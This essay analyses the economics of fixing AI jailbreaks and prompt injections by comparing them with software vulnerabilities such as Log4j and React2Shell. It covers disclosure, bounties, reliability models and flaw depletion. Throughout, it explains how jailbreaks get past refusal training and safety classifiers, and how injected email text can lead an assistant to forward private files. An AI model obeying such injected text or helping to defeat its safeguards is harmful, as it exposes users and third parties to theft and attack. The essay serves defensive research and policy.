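# The economics of fixing jailbreaks compared with software vulnerabilities

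## Software vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that lets someone break its security rules, for instance by running their own commands on a company's server. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it gives help its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. All three cost money to find and fix, and often the people who pay didn't make the mistake. A fix here means any change that stops a known flaw from being exploited.

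Software companies, governments and independent researchers have spent decades developing ways to handle vulnerabilities, including rewards for those who report them, rules about secrecy, public catalogues and severity scores. AI developers now use the same methods for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### The life of one vulnerability

Log4j is a free component that programmers use to record what a system is doing. In July 2013 a community member submitted a new feature, and the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted it. The feature contained a flaw that let an outsider take control of a machine running it, and nobody reported the flaw for eight years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, concluded in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have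 caught the error in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for one.

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j, a description of the flaw, the location of the faulty code and a working demonstration. The engineer and Alibaba had done the work up to this point, and Apache's volunteers then had to write the patch. Apache wanted to move fast and judged that it could not keep the flaw secret while it did so, because too many organisations used Log4j. Its developers discussed the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, added it to the source code on 5 December and released a trial version the next day.

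On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not verify this. Apache brought its official release forward to 10 December, sixteen days after the engineer's email.

Installing the fix took far more work. Apache had no list of Log4j's users. Programmers had built the component into thousands of other packages, and many organisations did not know where they were running it. One US cabinet department told the Board that it spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which is more than sixteen years of full-time work for one person. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade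 or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. However, many organisations keep no records of such attacks and no authoritative count exists, so the damage is harder to estimate than the effort spent on the response.

A vulnerability in React, a widely used library for building websites, followed a similar course in 2025, though its defenders were richer. Lachlan Davidson, a developer, reported the flaw on 29 November through a reward programme run by Meta, which created React. The React Team had a fix by 1 December, according to its *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025). The team then spent two days helping hosting companies test the fix and set up temporary defences, and published the patch and the flaw together on 3 December. Working attack code was circulating publicly about 30 hours later, according to Davidson's page on the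 flaw, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, shows how delay in fixing a vulnerability could harm a website's owner. Attackers broke into one server on 5 December, two days after the vulnerability was published. By the evening of 7 December, several groups had planted their own malicious programs on it. The owner found out only because a visitor noticed that someone had defaced the site.

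Vercel, a company that maintains software built on React, bore much of the cost of protecting other people's websites. Its staff worked around the clock for at least two weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. Vercel also offered outsiders $50,000 for each verified way past its firewall and paid $1 million for 20 of them. The patch corrected the faulty code, but the firewall only screened incoming requests for signs of an attack, and researchers kept finding requests that it missed. AI developers rely heavily on this kind of screening.

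In *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found security economics, explained why such costs fall where they do. He compared insecurity on the internet to air pollution because people who connect insecure machines do not bear the full consequences, some of which fall on careful people. A company racing to dominate a market also has good reason to ship early and fix problems later. Log4j's maintainers were volunteers, not a company competing for a market, but most of the cost still fell on people who had no part in writing the code.

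Anderson's account of the life cycle also includes a hidden stage, in which an intelligence agency or a criminal group may find a flaw and use it quietly before an honest researcher rediscovers it. The Board looked for signs of this with the Log4j flaw. The earliest activity it could find dated from the start of December 2021, a week after the engineer's email, and looked like somebody testing the engineer's own demonstration.

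### Refusal training, safety classifiers and jailbreaks

Developers create a large language model by training a program on huge quantities of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. At that point the model has no particular tendency to refuse a request for help with a bomb. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations that show it declining dangerous requests. They also score the model's own responses and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring responses more likely.

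Training gives a model a tendency to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. No line of code contains that rule, so nobody can open a file and check whether it is correct. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that training approximates the boundary between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse. Better data can improve the approximation, but no model gets every case right, and jailbreaks exploit the errors.

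Early language models had little protection beyond refusal training, and jailbreaking them was trivial. Developers responded by adding safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Some classifiers also monitor the main model's internal activity. A forbidden request therefore has to get past several systems instead of one.

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). A developer can reduce the misses by accepting more false positives, and Anthropic has described doing this on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong computer security abilities released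 in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. The defence therefore also hinders people doing legitimate work, such as programmers looking for bugs in their own software.

A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of them, so an attacker can reuse it instead of starting again for each new question. Definitions of "universal" vary slightly. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, while CNAS applies the word to text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and would rank a jailbreak that covers several fields above one that covers a single field.

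CNAS recounts that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on an Anthropic defence without producing a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. Three months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The systems and attack methods differed, so the two figures do not measure a trend. They do show that a report of a jailbreak conveys very little unless it includes the jailbreak's scope and the effort required.

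Anthropic also has a category for minor jailbreaks, which elicit behaviour in the safety margin, or sometimes in ambiguous territory, but not the core behaviour the company wants to prevent. It placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 in this category. Anthropic has an interest in how flaws in its own product are graded, and a few days earlier CNAS had described the severity of the best-known case as contested.

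### Why prompt injection is a different problem

The user carries out a jailbreak but is the victim of a prompt injection, where the attacker is whoever wrote the text that the AI system reads on the user's behalf. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger. If the assistant complies, the user may never notice.

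The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the parts and train the model to give them different authority, but this too is a learned tendency and can fail. The danger grows with what the system can do, from producing a misleading summary if it only writes summaries to losing files, accounts and payments if it has access to them.

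Prompt injections and jailbreaks also create different incentives. Customers exposed to prompt injection want a fix, much as web server owners want a patch, and may leave a supplier that does not provide one, whereas jailbreakers want the fix to fail. The harm from a successful jailbreak falls mainly on third parties, such as the target of a cyberattack, who have no contract with the AI developer and may never learn that a model was involved. This is Anderson's pollution problem again, so customer pressure does less to limit jailbreaks. Customers may even oppose safeguards, since false positives affect them directly and almost none of the prevented harm would have.

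### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can apply a fix depends on where the model runs. Most people use hosted models, which stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can retrain the model or replace a classifier, and users get the change without installing anything. It can also look for patterns of misuse and close accounts, or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Fixing a model that exists only on its developer's servers involves no close equivalent to the long and expensive last stage of fixing Log4j, in which thousands of organisations hunted for copies of the component.

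An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot update or recall the copies. The developer may publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one, and they can leave out any classifier shipped with it. They can also remove the safety training. In an early demonstration, Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several such results, including this one. Even hosted models can lose their protections. Other researchers removed them from one through the service that let customers adapt it, though a developer can close such a service.

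Developers cannot recall old copies of an open-weight model, just as they cannot recall old copies of ordinary downloaded software such as Log4j. An organisation running an old version of Log4j is a potential victim, so it will usually install the patch once it knows about the problem and can spare the staff, but someone who keeps an open-weight model in order to misuse it will never install an update that makes it refuse.

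### What software security built

CERT/CC, a coordination centre that opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, is the oldest of the institutions that AI developers have inherited. It receives vulnerability reports and passes them to the people who can act on them. JPCERT/CC does similar work in Japan.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the maker about a vulnerability first and publishes it after an agreed delay, called the embargo. This practice settled a long dispute over how to disclose vulnerabilities. According to Anderson's *Economics*, publishing at once might leave users exposed for months, while researchers who reported privately risked getting a legal threat and then seeing the maker do nothing.

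A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In 2019 Apple announced one offering up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on its phones. Bounties compete with exploit brokers, firms such as Zerodium that buy flaws and sell them to governments, which want the flaws to stay unfixed so they can use them.

Two standards give all these parties a common way to describe vulnerabilities. CVE gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, and CVSS scores its severity from 0 to 10. The Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-44228, scored 10, as did the flaw in React four years later.

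AI developers have begun to copy much of how the software industry handles vulnerabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a bounty-style programme for reports of jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process for taking in jailbreak reports, reproducing the attacks, assessing them and deciding what to publish.

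Bounties, embargoes, severity scores and the other institutions for handling software vulnerabilities developed around flaws like the one in Log4j. An engineer at Alibaba could point to the faulty code, Apache could correct it, and the identifier refers only to that error. When researchers found four more vulnerabilities in Log4j within weeks, Apache could give each a separate number and tell users what to upgrade. A model that refuses a dangerous request in most wordings but answers it in a few has no faulty line of code to point to. It is unclear whether the same institutions can work when the flaw is not a single error.

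## What it means for a flaw to be distributional

A distributional flaw is a tendency to fail on some share of a vast range of inputs. A change can make the failures rarer but not eliminate them. A model that answers one in a thousand disguised requests for bomb-making instructions has this kind of flaw. Retraining might cut the share to one in a million, but nobody would have grounds to think it was zero. A discrete flaw, by contrast, has an identifiable cause, and a correct change removes it entirely. The Log4j vulnerability came from one feature, so removing that feature removes the vulnerability.

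The difference between jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities shows in how developers describe their fixes. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by Amazon researchers. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and a US government testing centre confirmed the figure. If a software company announced that a patch worked 99% of the time, it would usually be admitting that it had not found the cause of the vulnerability.

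### How fixing wears down discrete flaws

Software engineers have a simple model of how a program improves as its developer fixes the flaws that show up in use. Suppose normal use triggers a flaw p times an hour on average, and the developer removes the flaw the first time it causes a failure. The chance that the flaw survives t hours is e^(-pt). While it survives, it causes an average of p failures an hour, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is p × e^(-pt).

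If t is 10,000 hours, a flaw that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining. A flaw that causes a failure once in a million hours almost certainly remains but hardly matters. The flaw that adds most to the expected failure rate has a rate of 1/t, here once in 10,000 hours. It has a 37% chance of remaining and adds 1/(et) to the expected failure rate.

A program that started with N flaws therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). Bishop and Bloomfield published this bound in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996). With 1,000 flaws and 10,000 hours, the bound is about 0.037 failures an hour, or one every 27 hours. Most programs should do better, because their flaws will not all have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate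 Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, independently reached a similar result using methods from thermodynamics. They wanted to explain why, in IBM's records of mainframe bugs, the failure rate of a large system falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is testing time, even though the chance that any one bug survives falls exponentially with testing. They argue that a large program contains bugs of every degree of rarity. Once testers have dealt with the bugs that appear within an hour, most failures come from bugs that take ten hours to appear, and later from bugs that take a hundred.

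In their model, ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth. But each tenfold increase removes only about as many bugs as the previous one did, so a program can become very reliable while most of its bugs remain. Depletion, the fall in the number of flaws as people find and fix them, can be slight even when the risk drops a lot.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, list the bound's assumptions: the pattern of inputs stays the same, different flaws cause different failures, removing one flaw does not change the rates of the others, and the developer corrects each flaw as soon as it appears. Real developers can be slower. According to Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. If a flaw has to cause eight failures before anyone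 corrects it, the bound still applies but rises eightfold, from 0.037 to about 0.29 failures an hour.

The assumption about inputs is harder to defend, because attackers do not use a program the way its customers do. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) works through a toy program with two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of their inputs down one branch and later users split evenly between the two, the reliability bound becomes 17 times worse. Brady and colleagues saw the same effect in their own work, where a program that had come to look reliable would show several important bugs soon after a new tester took it over. Like a new tester, an attacker tries different inputs, and has a strong interest in finding the branches that nobody checked.

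Anderson gives an extreme example in which fixing discrete flaws achieves almost nothing. A system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to appear, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, with only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. By the same arithmetic, fixing those bugs raises the attacker's expected search from 1,000 hours to 1,001. A programmer could remove the cause of each bug, but together the bugs behave like a distributional flaw.

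### Repeated attempts against a distributional flaw

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is informative only when there are many tests relative to the number of flaws. In the version that counts tests instead of hours, the chance of failure on the next test is below N/(eT) after T tests of a system with N flaws. With a million flaws and 100,000 tests, the bound is 3.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Brady and colleagues could assume that tests would outnumber bugs because they expected the number of lines of code to cap the number of bugs, but there is no similar cap on the number of ways to word a forbidden request.

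For a language model, it makes more sense to start from the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 - (1-p)^n. When p is 1%, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 69 attempts. If the developer cuts p to 0.01%, the attacker needs about 6,900. At one attempt a minute, that increases the time from about an hour to about 115 hours, but an attacker who keeps trying still succeeds eventually.

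In this formula, neither the attacker's failed attempts nor the defender's tests change p, however many there are. Only a change to the model or its classifiers does. How far p then falls depends on the change, and no general law like 1/t predicts it.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate p from test results. CNAS reports 198,000 attempts on an Anthropic defence without a universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, p would be smaller than about 1 in 66,000 with 95% confidence. But testers learn from their failures and copy each other's ideas, so the attempts were not independent. p also depends on the method of attack as well as the defence, so someone with a better method would face a different p.

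Using the same p for every prompt is too simple. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own "elicitation probability", the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce 99 refusals and one harmful answer. If each query is sent once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of every query's chance of failing. This chance can be high even when no single query is reliable. For example, 10,000 queries that each work one time in 10,000 have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

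Larger numbers of queries also increase the risk because the best of 100,000 wordings is likely to be more effective than the best of 100. Jones and colleagues measured this improvement with queries that a model wrote to ask for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to forecast how effective the best query would be in much larger ones. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation, and then confirmed the pattern on a smaller scale with whole answers.

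These forecasts assume that queries in real use resemble those in the test, and that the attacker does not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. Bishop found the same weakness in the software bound. A developer can use such a forecast to estimate what heavy but unskilled misuse would achieve, but it is less useful for estimating what a determined expert would achieve.

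Jailbreaks and software bugs have closely related statistics. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that, for any one prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed drops exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many prompts, the success rate follows a much slower curve (a power law), because some prompts are far harder than others. Brady and colleagues had used the same reasoning to derive a 1/t failure rate from bugs that each follow an exponential curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve for jailbreaks is a clean power law.

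p is also hard to measure because the result depends on what counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent unchanged requests to a model many times. When they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack worked on 100% of the requests. When another AI model judged the answers, the figure was 50%, and an informal check by hand gave 42%. Even the lowest figure means that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. But if a developer reports that a fix has halved p, the drop may be due only to a change in how successes were counted.

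### SQL injection, memory errors and prompt injection

Some recurring classes of software flaw are much like the problems of language models. The most similar pair is prompt injection and SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to most databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the database may carry out part of the text as though the website's programmer had written it. In both attacks, a system treats someone else's data as an instruction.

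In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. He points out that a database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. They do this with parameterised queries, which tell the database in advance which part is data. The database then never runs that part, whatever it contains. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text, so there is no such separation to enforce.

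David C thinks the usual defences, such as marking which text is data, try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not make. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. This judgement is based on how current models work, and a future design that kept instructions and data apart inside the model would undermine it.

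SQL injection also shows how long a class of discrete flaws can last even when a complete remedy exists. The attack is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, by David C's account, and it took a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare on websites. A programmer could fix each vulnerable command by rewriting it, but new websites kept repeating the mistake, so anyone counting attacks across the whole internet would have seen something like a steady rate of failure. The flaw was still discrete for the owner of a single website, who could eliminate it by rewriting every vulnerable command on the site.

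Memory errors are a harder case. In some widely used programming languages, a programmer who forgets to check the length of an input may let it overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control. Correcting the check removes that error completely, but a large program may contain many others, and programmers add more as they write new code. Together, these errors can therefore behave like Anderson's million bugs.

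But the errors have a common cause that engineers can address, and some newer languages automatically rule out most of them. David C gives the example of a feature of ARM processors that labels regions of memory and blocks access when the labels don't match. There are only sixteen labels, so a bad access will sometimes match by chance, which means that software security also has probabilistic defences. A programmer can still correct the faulty line, though, while probabilistic defences may be the only ones available for a language model.

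Whether prompt injection counts as discrete or distributional also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A model's tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's email is distributional. If the surrounding software lets the model forward private files while it is reading that email, the permission is an ordinary design error, and a programmer can remove it. David C relies on this distinction when he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He also endorses a rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a bad use for a language model.

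This approach is harder to apply to jailbreaks. A company can stop an assistant from forwarding files by removing a permission, but when the answer itself is harmful, no permission can block it without also blocking useful answers. Developers can still make discrete mistakes in the systems around a model. For example, a developer might forget to run its safety classifier on one of the ways customers reach the model. Connecting the classifier would fix that mistake completely, but the classifier would still miss some attacks.

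### Vassilev's proof

In May 2026, Vassilev, a scientist at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails (including safety training, classifiers and any other rules or filters) can be robust against every prompt. This looks like a much stronger claim than David C's.

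Vassilev's argument adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no fixed, finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. He treats guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof. He first assumes that prompts can have any length. The set of prompts that a policy blocks is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text.

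Some prompts can only be printed by a long computer program, because they have no shorter description. A program could search through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some blocked prompt needs a program longer than n, and then print that prompt. If n is large enough, this searching program is itself shorter than n. If it found such a proof, it would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never verify such a proof, although infinitely many blocked prompts do need programs longer than n.

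This limits what a checker can prove, but not obviously what a guardrail can block. The unprovable fact concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can refuse the prompt without establishing that fact. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that rejected every prompt would be finite and impossible to jailbreak, though useless. To get from the theorem to a successful jailbreak, one would have to show that some harmful prompts cannot be proved harmful by a finite checker, and that the guardrail allows any prompt it cannot prove harmful.

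Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of harmful ones could exist in principle. He correctly observes that Earth lacks the resources to test them all, but this is a practical limit rather than a logical one. The finite version of the theorem is satisfied even when the statement about program length is false, because a correct checker would not accept it.

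His practical conclusion probably still holds for any filter people would want to use. A useful model has to answer many requests close to the forbidden ones, and its training will have misjudged some of them. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) had earlier argued in *Jailbreak Paradox* that a perfect jailbreak classifier cannot exist, but they made an exception for the case where alignment has a fixed and deterministic definition. That exception matters because much of the difficulty in refusing requests is deciding which ones are harmful.

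Even if every usable set of guardrails has a hole, the hole may be hard to find. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, and people trust encryption because searching for the key would take too long. Successful prompts could also be rare even if there were infinitely many of them. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million, but a person picking numbers at random would need about 690,000 tries for an even chance of hitting one. Vassilev's theorem would hold whether p were 1% or one in a trillion.

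Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no recipe, and he recommends continuously searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails. In NIST's announcement of the proof, he describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Only measurements of costs can show whether developers can reach that state.

### The case against fixing

One could accept all of this and still conclude that fixing known jailbreaks is a waste of effort, because the supply of flaws is vast, each fix removes little of it, and the next flaw takes little effort to find. An attacker who loses one jailbreak would soon have another, so fixing known flaws would not lower the risk. The same argument could be made about ordinary software. Anderson's system with a million bugs also has a vast supply of flaws that each fix barely reduces, and an attacker with a government's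 budget might consider 1,000 hours little effort.

All three premises have to be true. If the supply is small, flaws will not stay cheap to find. If each fix removes a large part of the supply, the attacker's costs rise even if an enormous number of flaws remain. If the attacker can't afford to find the next flaw, a vast supply is of little use.

The rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that a second party finds independently within a given time, could help estimate the size of the supply. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If two teams each found 100 flaws and 20 were the same, a simple estimate of the total would be 500. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the easy ones. A falling rate of discovery under constant effort would suggest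 that the supply is running out.

These methods require people to agree on when two flaws are the same. In software, they can usually tell from the faulty code. Two jailbreak prompts with different wording might be two flaws or one technique, and the estimated supply of flaws could change enormously depending on how they are counted. Testing whether the same fix stops the teams' attacks would be more informative than comparing the wording.

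To find out how much each fix removes, a developer would need to test more than the reported attack. Anthropic's figure of over 99% describes one technique. A better test would be to give skilled attackers the same budget before and after the fix and compare their success, including with variants of the original attack. Software patches have a disadvantage here, since a patch for one faulty line normally does nothing about the others. Retraining a model changes weights that affect all its answers, so it might block attacks that nobody has found yet, but it might also weaken a refusal that used to work. Bishop and Bloomfield's assumption that removing one flaw leaves the others alone does not hold for this kind of fix, and the error could go in either direction.

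A fix that removes only a small share of the flaws may remove a larger share of the risk. Brady and colleagues' model implies this for random testing, because the flaws people find first tend to cause the most failures. Jones and colleagues likewise found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chance of success. Counting the remaining flaws therefore can't settle whether each fix removes little, because that premise is about the probability that attackers will succeed.

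The effort needed to find the next flaw is the easiest of the three to measure directly, in hours, attempts or money. A single result is again not enough, because a skilled team may find in an afternoon what an amateur would never find. It is more useful to measure how much the effort changes after a fix for attackers of similar skill. Anderson's main theorem is that, under ideal conditions, making bugs easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally, because defenders also find and remove more of them. If AI tools made jailbreaks ten times easier to find, defenders would get that benefit only if their fixes removed a substantial part of the supply.

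For hosted models, how much effort an attack takes also depends on whether the developer notices the failed attempts. David C expects attackers to have to refine their prompt injections, and recommends monitoring for the failures this produces. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, that falls to about 1%, and the attacker would need around 100 accounts on average instead of two. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how easily people can open new accounts. With an open-weight model, the attacker can make as many attempts as necessary without the developer seeing the failures.

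Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on attackers finding their own flaws, and many do not. The mass attacks on Log4j, for example, began only after the flaw became public. Fixing a published jailbreak stops people who can copy a prompt but could not have devised one. Records of misuse would help show how much harm those people do compared with attackers who can find the next jailbreak themselves.

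## Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

In 2014 Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy every software vulnerability on the market, offering ten times any competing bid, and make them all public so that they could be fixed. Geer was the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. The FBI and the intelligence agencies, which use such flaws themselves, objected that fixing them all would be unilateral disarmament.

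The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the answer depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, a flaw that the US government fixes may well be one that the Chinese government is already using, and enough effort can remove most of them. If they are plentiful, as Schneier thought they seemed to be, rival searchers will mostly hold different flaws, and fixing one side's flaws will barely reduce the other's supply.

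Suppose a program has 50 flaws, an attacker knows five of them, and a defender fixes 40 picked at random. On average the attacker has one flaw left, and there is a 31% chance that all five are gone. If the program has 5,000 flaws, 40 fixes cost the defender the same but have only about a 4% chance of removing any of the attacker's five.

Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they have looked instead at whether discoveries slow as a program ages and how often two people find the same flaw.

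### Whether discoveries slow down

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether the effort spent finding vulnerabilities had any measurable result. He started from the fact that publishing a vulnerability does harm as well as good, because many users take months to install a patch and attackers can use what they learned from the announcement in the meantime. If the finder had kept quiet, those attacks would have happened only if somebody else found the flaw.

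Let C_pub be the damage from attacks that follow publication, C_priv the damage from secret attacks by criminals who find the flaw first, and p the chance that criminals would find it. Publishing causes C_pub for certain. Silence causes an expected p × (C_priv + C_pub), because a flaw that criminals exploit eventually becomes public too. Publishing therefore does less damage only when p is greater than C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub). If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 80%.

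The size of the supply affects p, the chance that a criminal will come across a particular flaw. If the supply is practically endless, p is close to zero, and publishing the flaw only creates attacks.

Rescorla used the May 2003 version of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. For four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), he counted the flaws found each quarter after release. He also worked out when each of 1,391 flaws had entered the software, and tracked how quickly people found those introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000. If finding flaws was using them up, both counts should have fallen over time. In his regressions, none of the four operating systems showed a statistically significant fall, and among the yearly groups only the flaws introduced in 1999 showed one.

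He then pooled all the flaws, which exaggerates any decline because a recent program can't yet have old flaws. His fitted curve implies that half the flaws are found in a little under three years, although the paper gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. Even assuming a decline that fast, he found publication hard to justify, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, discovery by criminals has to do about 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher for publishing to be worthwhile. At a 12% discount rate, it has to do about 52% more. He doubted that the difference was so large, because flaws that criminals use widely tend to leak, by one estimate within about a month.

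This is weaker evidence for an endless supply than it may seem. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but he did not show that the rate was constant. His straight-line estimates sloped downwards for three of the four operating systems and for all four yearly groups, but the numbers were too small and erratic to distinguish most of those slopes from chance.

He also had no measure of how hard people were looking, and a steady rate of discovery could come from more people searching a shrinking supply of flaws. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and found that the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

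In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's result with better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, reasoning that if flaws were not running out there, they were presumably not running out in less careful projects either. They dated each flaw by searching the old source code for when it first appeared, rather than relying on a database.

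Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, and 87 of them had been in the code from the start of the study. Counting only those 87 removes the effect of new code. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a significant decline. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven statistical models, one of which passed their tests. By that model's estimates, the rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end, and people had found 68% of the old flaws, leaving about 40.

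So the supply shrank, but slowly. Of the old flaws reported during the study, half went unreported for at least 2.6 years, even though the developers had carried out an extensive audit beforehand. The decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla followed FreeBSD and Red Hat for about three years, so he might have missed a similar decline there. But he followed Windows NT and Solaris for nearly seven years, so a short study period doesn't explain those results.

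Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so some of the fall may reflect researchers losing interest in old code. They also counted closely related flaws, and some bundles of fixes, as single flaws, and acknowledge that the bundling may make depletion look faster than it was. Later work over a longer period still found a similar trend. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded that both became less vulnerable with age. They did not find that today's developers necessarily write more secure code.

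Finding flaws depletes the supply less when a project keeps changing its code, because the changes add new flaws. At least 61% of the code in the final OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in seven and a half years, which gave researchers time to work through it. Even so, later versions introduced 53 of the vulnerabilities in their data.

### How often two people find the same vulnerability

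The rediscovery rate is the other way to get at the supply. Two studies from 2017 came to quite different figures.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the records of a private group of vulnerability researchers, whom they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits (programs that make use of a vulnerability) from 2002 to 2016, all for zero-days, meaning flaws for which the maker had released no fix. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws other people had since found and made public. Outsiders exposed 0.87% of the stock in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than 18 months.

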